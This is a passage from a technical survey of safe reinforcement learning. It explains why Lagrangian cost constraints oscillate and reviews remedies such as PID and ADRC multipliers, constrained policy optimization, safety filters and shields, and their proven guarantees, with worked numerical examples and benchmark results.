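Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ each time. It chooses the risky policy, which is 0.9 over budget, so λ goes up by 0.9. This happens 12 times, until λ reaches 10.8 and the agent switches to the safe policy. That policy is 0.1 under budget, so λ takes nine updates to fall to 9.9, and the agent switches back. From then on, one policy in ten is risky. The average of these policies is exactly the best solution, with a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 1, but no single policy has those values. Stopping training gives either a policy with a cost of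 1 or a policy with a reward of 0. A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.1, the agent still switches between the two policies, and the initial run of risky policies grows from 12 to 112.

Real networks change gradually, which turns the flips into waves. Suppose p moves at a rate κ(10 − λ), where κ is the learning rate of the policy, and λ moves at a rate η(p − 0.1). Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

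p″ = −κη(p − 0.1),

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The price keeps rising for as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. By then it is too high and pushes the cost well below. In less artificial problems, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can provide some friction.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares algorithms on four tasks, also reports large swings for PPO-Lagrangian and attributes them to the difficulty of choosing the Lagrange multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

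Proofs that these methods converge don't rule out the swings. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the budget before the multiplier takes full effect.

A fixed penalty for leaving the safe area would avoid the oscillation, but someone would have to guess how large to make it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot earned reward but spent far too much time outside the safe area. When the penalty was 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

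Starting with a very high multiplier and letting it fall can also cause problems. Achiam and colleagues found that an initial multiplier of 1,000 kept a point-shaped robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. *SHAPO* (2026) also reports that the initial multiplier affects the trade-off between safety and reward. The multiplier needed can also rise during training. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then its cost spiked. In the two-policy example, if the agent found a way to earn 20 from the risky policy instead of 10, the critical multiplier would double, and at λ = 10 the agent would go back to choosing the risky policy every time.

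### Damping the oscillation

The standard update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a PID controller, the proportional-integral-derivative design common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the current violation J_C − d, I is the running sum of violations, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three K values sets the strength of one term.

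The proportional term adds the missing friction to the spring equation, −κK_P·p′, which opposes movement and makes the swings die out. The derivative term can act before the agent exceeds its budget. Suppose the cost jumps from 0.02 to 0.08 with a budget of 0.1. With K_P = 1 and K_D = 5, the two new terms together raise the Lagrange multiplier by 0.28, although the agent is still within the budget.

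In the Safety Gym tests, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings while keeping reward high. Raising K_I alone also removed it, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and reward was lower. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot in a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot.

OmniSafe confirms that PID markedly reduces the largest violations, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. In its test with a simulated car, PID reduced the average cost during training from 16.65 to 13.72, but the cost exceeded by the worst 1 per cent of runs rose from about 64 to 83.

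Another remedy changes what the policy maximises. The augmented Lagrangian subtracts a further penalty proportional to the square of the violation. In the two-policy example the agent then maximises

10p − λ(p − 0.1) − (ρ/2)(p − 0.1)²,

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This expression has a single peak, at p = 0.1 + (10 − λ)/ρ, as long as that value is between 0 and 1. Take ρ = 10, start at λ = 0 and use ρ as the step size for the multiplier. The agent first chooses p = 1, so λ becomes 9. It then chooses p = 0.2, λ becomes 10, and the next policy is p = 0.1, where it stays. The last policy is now the right one, although the first two were over budget.

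*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies this idea to making the last policy converge, not just the average. In its robot simulations, it selects the settings with the highest reward among those that meet a slightly relaxed budget, so a policy that passes may still slightly exceed the original budget.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) adjust the correction to how sensitive the cost is to the policy's weights. If a policy is over budget by g and the cost changes by s per unit of movement in the weights, the shortest move back to the budget is about g/s long. For a violation of 0.5, that is 0.1 where the cost is steep (s = 5) and 1 where it is shallow (s = 0.5). A method that ignores the slope will overshoot in the first case and correct too slowly in the second. Their extra term disappears once the policy is within budget,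 so it doesn't change which policy is best. They report that training gets back within budget faster and loses less reward on the way.

#### Disturbance-rejecting control

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID settings that work for one task often fail for another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats every influence on the cost other than the multiplier, including measurement noise and policy changes, as one unknown disturbance. A small estimator tracks this disturbance, and the multiplier compensates for it.

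The method also replaces the fixed target d with one that starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at 100 and isn't changing, the budget d is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 80 after 10 units of time and 28 after 50. The method therefore allows violations early in training in exchange for fewer swings later.

They tested it with four learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, pushing an object with a car and driving a racing car to a goal. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost was over the budget.

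| Task | Learning algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| Pushing | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| Pushing | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| Pushing | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| Driving to a goal | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| Driving to a goal | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| Driving to a goal | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| Driving to a goal | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row, but the improvement is close to zero for two of the algorithms on the second task, and even its best result is over budget 29 per cent of the time. Much of the benefit comes from the moving target. In one PPO experiment on the driving task, removing it raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, while PID's rate was 79 per cent.

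Violations also continued after training. In a separate swimming task, the final policies trained with ADRC had violation rates of 12 and 14 per cent, compared with 38 and 28 per cent for the corresponding PID policies. "Safe at convergence" applies to the theoretical limit, which a real training run may not reach.

### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier controls only the average cost over all starting states. Suppose a delivery robot begins half its trips at a quiet junction, where its expected cost is 0.01, and half at a busy one, where it is 0.19. The average is 0.1, which satisfies a budget of 0.1 even though the expected cost from the busy junction is almost twice that. A state-wise constraint requires the cost to be within the limit from every starting state, so it needs a multiplier λ(s) for each one. When states are continuous, this means infinitely many multipliers,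 so designers train another neural network to produce them.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the oscillation worse. Changing the network's weights to raise the multiplier at an obstacle also raises it in harmless places nearby. Once the policy has learned to avoid the obstacle, it collects little new data around it, so the network may lose the high multiplier that was keeping the agent away.

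Their method combines the squared penalty with a different way of training the network. It first computes the price that each sampled state ought to have,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the estimated future cost from state s. It then fits the network to these targets, as one would fit a curve to data. The older approach nudges the weights in the direction of the violation, which can change λ(s) by quite different amounts from those the theory calls for.

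In eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, the new method had the best overall balance of reward and cost. The older multiplier network oscillated strongly, as did the new one when it used the older update. As a robot's speed increased, the area of high learned multipliers around an obstacle extended outwards, consistent with the robot's longer braking distance. However, the experiments allowed an estimated future cost of up to 0.1 from each state because a limit of zero made the policies too cautious. The convergence proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

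It isn't settled whether the extra network helps enough to justify using it. *EigenSafe* (2025) starts from a theory that requires a multiplier for every state and action, but in practice it uses a single multiplier, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues object that a single multiplier tends to make the agent too cautious in safe places and leave it unsafe in hazardous ones.

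### Keeping every policy within the budget

All the methods so far let the agent go over budget and then raise the price. Constrained Policy Optimization tries to prevent this by taking small steps that it predicts will be safe. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

- predicted cost: J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
- limited change: the average divergence between the new policy and the current policy π_k is at most δ.

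A_C(s, a) is how much more future cost action a causes in state s than the current policy does on average, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. The second condition defines a trust region. It is necessary because the prediction uses data from the current policy, which contain little information about states that only a very different policy would visit.

The method also computes a Lagrange multiplier, but it does so from scratch at each update and therefore has no outdated price to correct. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

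d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound shrinks with the step size, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

The working algorithm approximates the two conditions further and shortens any step that fails them on the sampled data. If the current policy is so far over budget that no allowed step would fix it, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a recovery step to lower the cost. Achiam and colleagues also tighten the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon.

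In the original experiments with Constrained Policy Optimization, which used a point-shaped robot, a four-legged one and a simple humanoid, the cost went almost straight to the limit and stayed there. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier with the same kind of policy update often corrected too much or too little. The tighter constraint removed nearly all of the remaining excess. Later tests were less favourable. In the car test in *Saute RL*, the average cost was 16.75 with Constrained Policy Optimization and 19.88 with no constraint, and *OmniSafe* reports that the method's violations fluctuated widely.

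*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) updates the policy by first improving the reward inside the trust region and then moving the result to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. This repairs the policy at every step of the search, and it has the same weakness as action projection in the two-machine example, because the nearest safe policy may not be the most rewarding one. In OmniSafe's tests, it had fewer violations and lower reward than Constrained Policy Optimization.

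*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) extends the trust-region approach to constraints that must hold in individual states with high probability. The method still needs recovery steps because approximation errors can produce a policy that breaks a constraint.

#### Barrier penalties

A barrier penalty makes the objective fall without limit as the cost approaches the budget. In the two-policy example, the agent could maximise

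10p + μ·log(0.1 − p),

where μ sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0.1, so the agent never gets there. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.1 − μ/10. With μ = 0.1 the agent takes the risky policy 9 per cent of the time and earns 0.9 instead of 1. With μ = 0.01 it earns 0.99, but the barrier is then so steep near the budget that a slightly too large step lands on the other side.

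When a policy's average cost exceeds the budget, the logarithm is undefined and gives no direction back. Stooke and colleagues call this a practical problem because barrier methods usually assume that the search starts with a safe policy. An untrained network may not be safe, and a noisy measurement can put even a safe policy's measured cost over the budget. This barrier acts on the average cost of the whole policy, whereas a barrier function in a safety filter limits each action.

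#### Limiting the cost of exploration

Keeping each policy within budget doesn't help if the agent tries other actions to gather data, as off-policy algorithms often do. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) limits how far each exploratory action may stray from the policy's own action. Suppose the budget is 10, the policy's own action has an estimated cost of 8, and exploring in a promising direction adds 4 per unit of distance. The agent may then go at most half a unit in that direction. If the estimate is already above 10, the agent has to explore towards lower cost.

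The calculation relies on the cost critic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of exploration is not effectively controlled early in training, when the critic has seen little data.

### Keeping every run and every action safe

Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits on average cost from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step, whatever happens. The torque limit on a robot's motor is an instantaneous constraint, for example, because the motor may burn out the first time it exceeds the limit.

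*Saute RL* moves towards this stricter goal by adding the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. In the car test, the average cost during training was 0.22, compared with 13.72 for PID, and at least 99 per cent of runs had no cost. Failures were therefore rare, but they were not mild, since the runs that did have a cost must have averaged 22 or more.

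#### Safe sets that grow with data

If nobody knows where the safe region ends, the agent can start in a small part that is known to be safe and use measurements to extend it. Suppose engineers want to run a conveyor belt as fast as possible. They know that its safety margin changes by at most 2 units for each extra metre per second, and at 1 metre per second they measure a margin of 3. Any speed up to 2.5 must be safe. They try 2.5, measure a margin of 1 and can add speeds up to 3. At 3 they measure 0.4, so they can go up to 3.2. The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks, and every test stays within the safe region.

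Safety depends entirely on the assumption about how fast the margin changes. If the true limit were 4 units instead of 2, the margin at 2.5 could have been −3, and the first test might have caused an accident. With noisy measurements, a statistical model can provide a cautious lower estimate of the margin, but that estimate must remain valid as the system repeatedly reuses its data. Hashimoto and colleagues leave this problem open for shields.

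In a sequential task, each new state must also have a safe continuation. The safe set can only grow outwards from where it starts. If speeds between 4 and 5 made the belt resonate dangerously, the engineers would never discover that speeds above 5 were safe.

#### Feasible policy iteration

Feasible policy iteration also enlarges a safe region, but its region depends on the current policy. The method first estimates F(s), which measures future rule violations under that policy from each state s. The states where F is zero form the policy's feasible region, since the policy will never break the rule from there. Inside this region, the method updates the policy to increase the reward, using only actions that keep it in the region. Outside, it ignores the reward and updates the policy to reduce F.

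If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but its first policy brakes only half as hard, that policy needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At that speed, a state 30 metres from the wall is outside the policy's feasible region, although full braking would stop the car in 25 metres. Updates outside the region teach the car to brake harder, which moves the boundary from 50 metres towards 25. Updates inside the region cannot shrink it, because every permitted action leads to a state from which the old policy could still stop in time.

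This argument holds only if F is exact. If a neural network estimates F too low in a doomed state, the region wrongly includes that state. In the comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, feasible policy iteration had the opposite problem and was too conservative in the button-pressing tasks.

#### Action masking

Action masking blocks unsafe actions, so an agent can take one only if the mask is wrong. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) use masking in a simulated mobile phone network where each base station has an energy budget and each phone may switch between stations only a limited number of times. Both limits must hold in every run. Jeong and colleagues point out that learned penalties alone can't guarantee this, so they mask any action that would exceed either limit.

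The mask does not ensure that a station uses its budget well. If a station may be active in 60 of 100 time slots, it could use all 60 at the start and then leave its users without service. Jeong and colleagues therefore also use learned multipliers, which encourage the stations to spread their energy use over the whole period. They compare ordinary multipliers, which change after each complete run, with multipliers that change in every time slot. Those that change in every slot can be learned in a single run, but under tight budgets they may grow too slowly and restrain energy use too late. Rescaling them largely fixed this.

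Jeong and colleagues' mask is easy to compute because each action uses a known amount of a countable resource. A mask for the car approaching a wall would need the same invariant safe set as a shield. They apply their mask when the trained policy is in use, where it works much like a filter. If a mask also operates during training, the agent learns only from actions that the mask permits.

With continuous actions, a designer can rescale the policy's output to fit the safe range instead of removing unsafe actions from a list. Suppose the safe accelerations are between −8 and −4 metres per second per second, and the policy produces a number from −1 to 1. An output of −1 then gives −8, 0 gives −6 and 1 gives −4. Projection would change every acceleration above −4 to −4, whereas rescaling always turns different outputs into different actions. However, the same output gives different accelerations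 in different states, so the agent has to learn a policy that accounts for this.

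## What has been proved about each approach

Masking and filtering both require information about which actions are safe. Oh and colleagues' theorem about training with a filter in place assumes that this information is exact. The results for constrained training require less knowledge of the environment, but they limit average cost and often apply to a mixture of policies that nobody would deploy.

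### Training behind a perfect filter

The theorem concerns an environment with a set of failure states that the agent must avoid with probability 1. Let Ω be the largest invariant safe set. A filter φ is perfect if, in every state s in Ω,

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the agent proposes
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Oh and colleagues claim that an agent with such a filter never leaves Ω, even during training. They also claim that any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments converges in the filtered one. Finally, they claim that if the trained policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

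Safety follows by induction, because the agent starts in Ω and every executed action keeps it there. Existing convergence proofs apply to the filtered environment because it is an ordinary environment with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards.

For optimality, the proof compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

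where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The equation for the best safe policy has no filter, and its maximum runs over safe actions only. But the two maxima are equal. Nothing unsafe gets through the filter, and every safe action does, because the agent can simply propose it. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal too. A policy also earns exactly as much in the filtered environment as the policy and filter earn together in the real one, so a shortfall of ε stays ε.

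The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. In the two-machine example, switching both machines off scores −40 and projection scores −10, but under either filter the agent can learn to propose (0.2, 1.8) and score −3.6. The choice of replacement may affect how long learning takes, which the theorem does not bound.

Oh and colleagues call direct optimisation over safe policies a benchmark that no practical algorithm can realise. That seems too strong when the actions can be listed, because a mask built from Ω would leave exactly the safe actions and lead to the same equation. The theorem shows that correcting actions during training need not lower the final reward, but not that correction is better than searching only among safe policies.

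### What the theorem assumes

The filter needs an exact specification of Ω. If it enforces a limit of 1.8 kilowatts on the circuit that can carry 2, the circuit stays safe, but the best attainable score falls from −3.6 to about −4.36. If it enforces 2.2 kilowatts instead, the agent will learn to draw 2.2 because doing so raises the score to about −2.92, and it will overload the circuit every time.

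Oh and colleagues used learned filters in their simulations. One let some violations through, while another, which simulated a fallback manoeuvre ending in a stop, had none. The second filter isn't necessarily perfect, because it blocks an action whenever its own fallback can't stop the car, even if a better fallback might. The safety claim still holds for it, but the optimality claim holds only relative to the states its fallback can handle.

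Ω must also contain at least one state. If a gust of wind could be arbitrarily strong, however rarely, every action could lead to failure and Ω would be empty. The theorem therefore suits systems whose disturbances have known limits.

Every training run has to start inside Ω. Oh and colleagues prove that no filter could remove this condition. If some fixed policy could stay safe with certainty from a state outside Ω, the states from which it does so would form an invariant safe set. Adding them to Ω would produce a larger invariant safe set, which is impossible because Ω is already the largest. From outside Ω, a good policy may still make failure unlikely, but the theorem doesn't cover what the filter should do there.

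The environment's behaviour must not change either. If wear reduces a car's braking from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 33 metres instead of 25 to stop from 20 metres per second, and the old filter will let it into states from which it can't avoid the wall. Updating the filter during training restores safety, but it also changes the environment the agent learns in, so the convergence claim no longer follows. An opponent who adapts to the policy causes the same problem.

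Finally, the deployed system must use the same filter as in training. An agent trained with the projection filter might learn to propose (1.2, 2.8), which the filter changes to (0.2, 1.8). If engineers later install a filter that switches both machines off, the circuit stays safe, but the same proposal scores −40 and the policy no longer performs well.

### Why a filter added later is different

A perfect filter keeps even an unconstrained policy safe. But the optimality claim depends on how close the policy is to the best one in the filtered environment, and training without the filter does not bring it closer. The unconstrained policy proposes (2, 2), which is optimal without the limit but scores −10 after projection, so its ε is 6.4. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only the −10 that the policy already scores.

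In a task with many steps, the loss can be much larger. For example, a robot may have learned to drive straight to its goal in an environment where pillars did no harm. If a filter then stops it in front of a pillar, the policy proposes driving forward again, the filter stops it again, and the robot may never arrive. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies that did not account for a filter kept triggering it and oscillated, a behaviour known as chattering.

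They call their own policies "filter-agnostic", meaning that the learning algorithm needs no description of the filter. The filter still affects the states and rewards that the algorithm receives at every training step, and the proof relies on this.

### How projection can stall learning

A projection filter can be treated as part of the environment, so that training uses only its effects, or as the last layer of the policy, so that training also differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same for both, because in each case a state leads to a proposed action, then to a projected action, and then to the next state and reward.

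For some algorithms, training is the same too. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates throughout training for A2C (advantage actor-critic) if the initial weights are the same. A2C draws its actions at random from a learned distribution and estimates only the values of states. The updates differ for TD3, a deterministic algorithm that improves its policy by following the slope of a critic with respect to the action.

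Action aliasing can remove the part of that slope needed to improve the policy. Suppose the circuit could carry 5 kilowatts, so that (2, 2) was safe, and the policy began by proposing (3, 3). Projection turns this into (2.5, 2.5), which scores −2.5. Training shifts power from the second machine to the first until the proposal is (3.4, 2.6), which becomes (2.9, 2.1) and scores −0.9. Training then stalls, because lowering both numbers by 0.1, to (3.3, 2.5), leads to the same executed action and score. A perfectly accurate critic is therefore flat in the direction of the safe set, and the policy never reaches (2, 2), which would score 0.

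Moving the filter into the policy doesn't help. The critic now evaluates executed actions, and at (2.9, 2.1) its slope is (−1.8, −1.8), which is correct because both machines should get less power. But the derivative of the projection turns a slope (g₁, g₂) into ((g₁ − g₂)/2, (g₂ − g₁)/2), so equal components cancel to (0, 0). Markgraf and colleagues expect this version to be worse in practice. The cancellation is exact, whereas with the filter outside the policy, a learned critic is never perfectly flat and its errors may leave some slope to follow.

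This also limits how much designers can rely on the theorem of Oh and colleagues, whose convergence claim covers algorithms that would reach the optimum given enough exploration. An agent that sometimes tries random actions will eventually enter the safe set and find the better score, but an agent that only follows the local slope may not.

#### Remedies and their results

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is the squared-distance penalty described earlier, multiplied by a weight w. The critic then learns about both current and future penalties. When the filter is in the policy, designers can add the squared distance to the policy's training loss, but this accounts only for the current step and can bring a proposal only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties. Its slope doesn't pass through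 the projection, so the projection can't cancel it.

They tested these methods on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. The table shows average returns with TD3, and returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among four values of w.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
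|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, as the analysis predicts. Both remedies for this version improved its results on every task. However, choosing the best of four weights after the fact favours the remedies somewhat, and returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 20 in the navigation task. Training with the filter in the policy also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long, because each update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem.

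A penalty meant to make the policy rely less on the filter can also lower returns and increase interventions. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the shortest safe route runs close to unsafe actions. With A2C and a penalty weight of 2, the average return in this task fell from −19.5 to −56.1, and the average number of interventions rose from 57 to 100.

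### Duality and the learned policy

Even at the best multiplier λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian may be higher than the best reward achievable within the constraints, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin (Slater's condition).

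Their proof is based on how the best reward changes with the budget. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky policy, a budget of 0 allows a reward of 0 and a budget of 1 allows 10. An agent that mixes the two policies equally has an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 5, so a budget of 0.5 must allow at least 5. The same argument works for any two budgets. The curve of best reward against budget therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and a standard theorem rules out a gap for such curves. Paternain and colleagues show that each mixture corresponds to an ordinary policy, because the visit frequencies that policies can produce form a convex set.

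The argument works only if policies can be random. With only deterministic policies, the best reward within a budget of 0.1 is 0, as shown earlier, but the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, λ = 10, is still 1, which leaves a gap of 1.

Slater's condition also fails when the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, because no policy can then have a cost below the budget. Oh and colleagues point out that their own requirement amounts to a constrained MDP with a zero budget. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the strictest safety rule.

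A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network's action probabilities are within ε of a given policy's in every state, the two policies' visit frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of up to 0.1. A sufficiently expressive network can make the resulting loss as small as required, but training may still fail to find the weights that do so.

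#### From a mixture to a single policy

A zero duality gap does not guarantee that the final policy is good. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. To use the mixture, an operator would have to store every policy and pick one at random. The budget holds on average over that choice, but the chosen policy may greatly exceed it.

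Their remedy adds a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, so that each price has a single best policy. In the two-policy example, the agent then maximises

10p − λ(p − 0.1) + τH(p),

where H is the entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 0.5, the best p falls smoothly as λ rises and is exactly 0.1 at λ ≈ 11.1. Without the bonus, the agent jumped between p = 1 and p = 0.

To reach a final policy within ε of the optimum, the simplest algorithm analyzed needs a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε⁵. Starting from a nearly exact solution of the first unconstrained problem reduces this to 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. A version that nearly solves a whole learning problem before each change to the penalty for violating the constraints reduces it to 1/ε², so halving the error takes 4 times as many.

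Most earlier results of this kind assumed that the agent might start in any state, which is awkward for a safety problem because a crash is unavoidable from some states. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption. Their proofs cover only policies stored as tables and policies that weight a fixed list of features, so they don't extend to the deep networks that most robots use.

Constrained Policy Optimization instead guarantees a bound on how far each new policy can exceed the safety limit. As the previous section showed, this bound can allow an excess of about 140 with ordinary settings. The allowed excess shrinks with the square root of the trust region's size δ, so reducing it to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) object in *PROSH* that methods of this type provide no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

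### Average cost and single runs

Even if all these difficulties disappeared and training returned the best policy within the budget, that policy could still cause catastrophes. How often it could do so depends on the cost that designers assign to them. With a budget of 25, an accident with a cost of 1,000 may happen in up to 2.5 per cent of runs if nothing else has a cost. Raising the accident's cost to 1,000,000 lowers the limit to 25 runs in a million. Only an infinite cost would lower it to zero, but the duality theorem requires finite costs.

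Discounting weakens the guarantee further. If a crash counts as 1 and γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.0066. A policy that crashed at step 500 in every run would satisfy a budget of 0.01.

Designers can limit the worst cases instead of the average. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, where the designer chooses what share of all runs to count. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, then requiring the worst 1 per cent of runs to average at most 0.1 limits crashes to one run in a thousand. This is ten times stricter than an expected-cost budget of 0.01, but it still allows some crashes. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such constraints often don't fit the linear structure of constrained MDPs and so need specialised algorithms.

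Requiring that no run fails avoids these problems where that is possible. If disturbances are unbounded, Ω may be empty, and a designer can at most limit the probability of failure or the average cost.

### ProSh

ProSh, short for Probabilistic Shielding via Risk Augmentation, applies a shield to an expected-cost budget without a model of the environment. It adds to the state a risk budget, the expected future cost the agent may still incur. A learned backup critic estimates the lowest possible future cost after each action. The policy outputs action probabilities and a share of the risk budget for each action, and the shield raises any share below the critic's estimate.

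If the average of these shares exceeds x, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring it down. Suppose x is 0.1, the policy chooses a risky action with a cost of 1 half the time, and the safe action costs nothing. Ignoring discounting, the average is 0.5. The shield therefore switches to the safe action with probability

(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0) = 0.8.

The risky action now has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which exactly meets the budget. An ordinary shield could only allow the risky action or block it. ProSh instead repairs the policy's probabilities before the agent acts. It does this throughout training, so the policy learns within the budget.

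Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most about

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c),

where x₀ is the initial risk budget, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and Δ is the backup critic's largest error in any state and for any action. This holds at every point in training. In their experiments γ_c is 0.995, so the excess can be up to 400 times the error. An error of 0.025 would allow an excess of 10, as much as the whole budget in four of their six tasks.

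Nobody can measure Δ during training, because it depends on states the agent has never visited. The bound is also weakest at the start, when the critic has been trained on little data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, but leave it to future work. Their optimality result applies only to deterministic environments.

Exploration loosens the bound again. If the agent takes an arbitrary action 1 per cent of the time and each step can cost at most 1, the formula adds about 134 to the bound, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. A designer could in theory lower x₀ to compensate, but no realistic budget is large enough to allow that.

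The observed costs were much lower than these bounds. In three training runs per task, ProSh stayed under budget throughout on two running and hopping tasks, and after a few steps on two circular driving tasks. On two harder tasks with hazards around a goal, its average cost stayed within the limit, but the spread between runs exceeded it on at least one. ProSh also earned less reward there than Constrained Policy Optimization, which exceeded the budget.

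### Computing exact safe sets

The guarantee of never failing depends on Ω, and computing Ω exactly is feasible only for small systems. The standard method, dynamic programming, divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the failures, as a shield does. With 100 grid points per dimension, a grid over a car's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A six-dimensional grid has 10¹², which takes 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per point, and a seventh dimension multiplies that by 100.

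Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous dimensions. Their simulated tasks provide 40 and 72 sensor readings. Many of these overlap, but a grid over 40 readings would have 10⁸⁰ cells, so the team trained neural networks to approximate Ω instead.

Another option is to compute a smaller invariant set with a simple shape. Markgraf and colleagues do this with zonotopes, a kind of symmetrical polytope that computers can handle efficiently, for their pendulum with two state dimensions and their quadrotor with six. Such a set keeps the system safe as long as the model and its disturbance limits are correct. The optimality theorem no longer fully applies, because the best safe policy may pass through states that the smaller set leaves out.

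## Simulated comparisons of violations and reward

In simulation, agents that train with a safety filter usually break the safety rule far less often than agents that train with a constraint, and they often earn as much reward. However, the comparisons are rarely even, because the filter usually starts with a model, a backup controller or a safe set, while the constrained agent has to learn from its own violations. Researchers also tend to count every violation as a failure, including those the constrained agent's budget allows.

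### A simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem about perfect filters on a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed goal without touching any of four pillars or the square wall around the area. In the Circle task, it gets the most reward by driving fast along the edge of a circle, and it must stay inside the wall.

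The comparison included four agents, two of which had a filter. The look-ahead filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can come to a stop in that time. The pillars and the wall don't move, so a stopped car stays safe. Instead of a simulation, the value filter uses a neural network that estimates how safe the car's state is. Both filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. Of the other two agents, one used SAC without a filter and the other used Constrained Policy Optimization. For unfiltered SAC, a violation ended the episode, so the car received no further reward.

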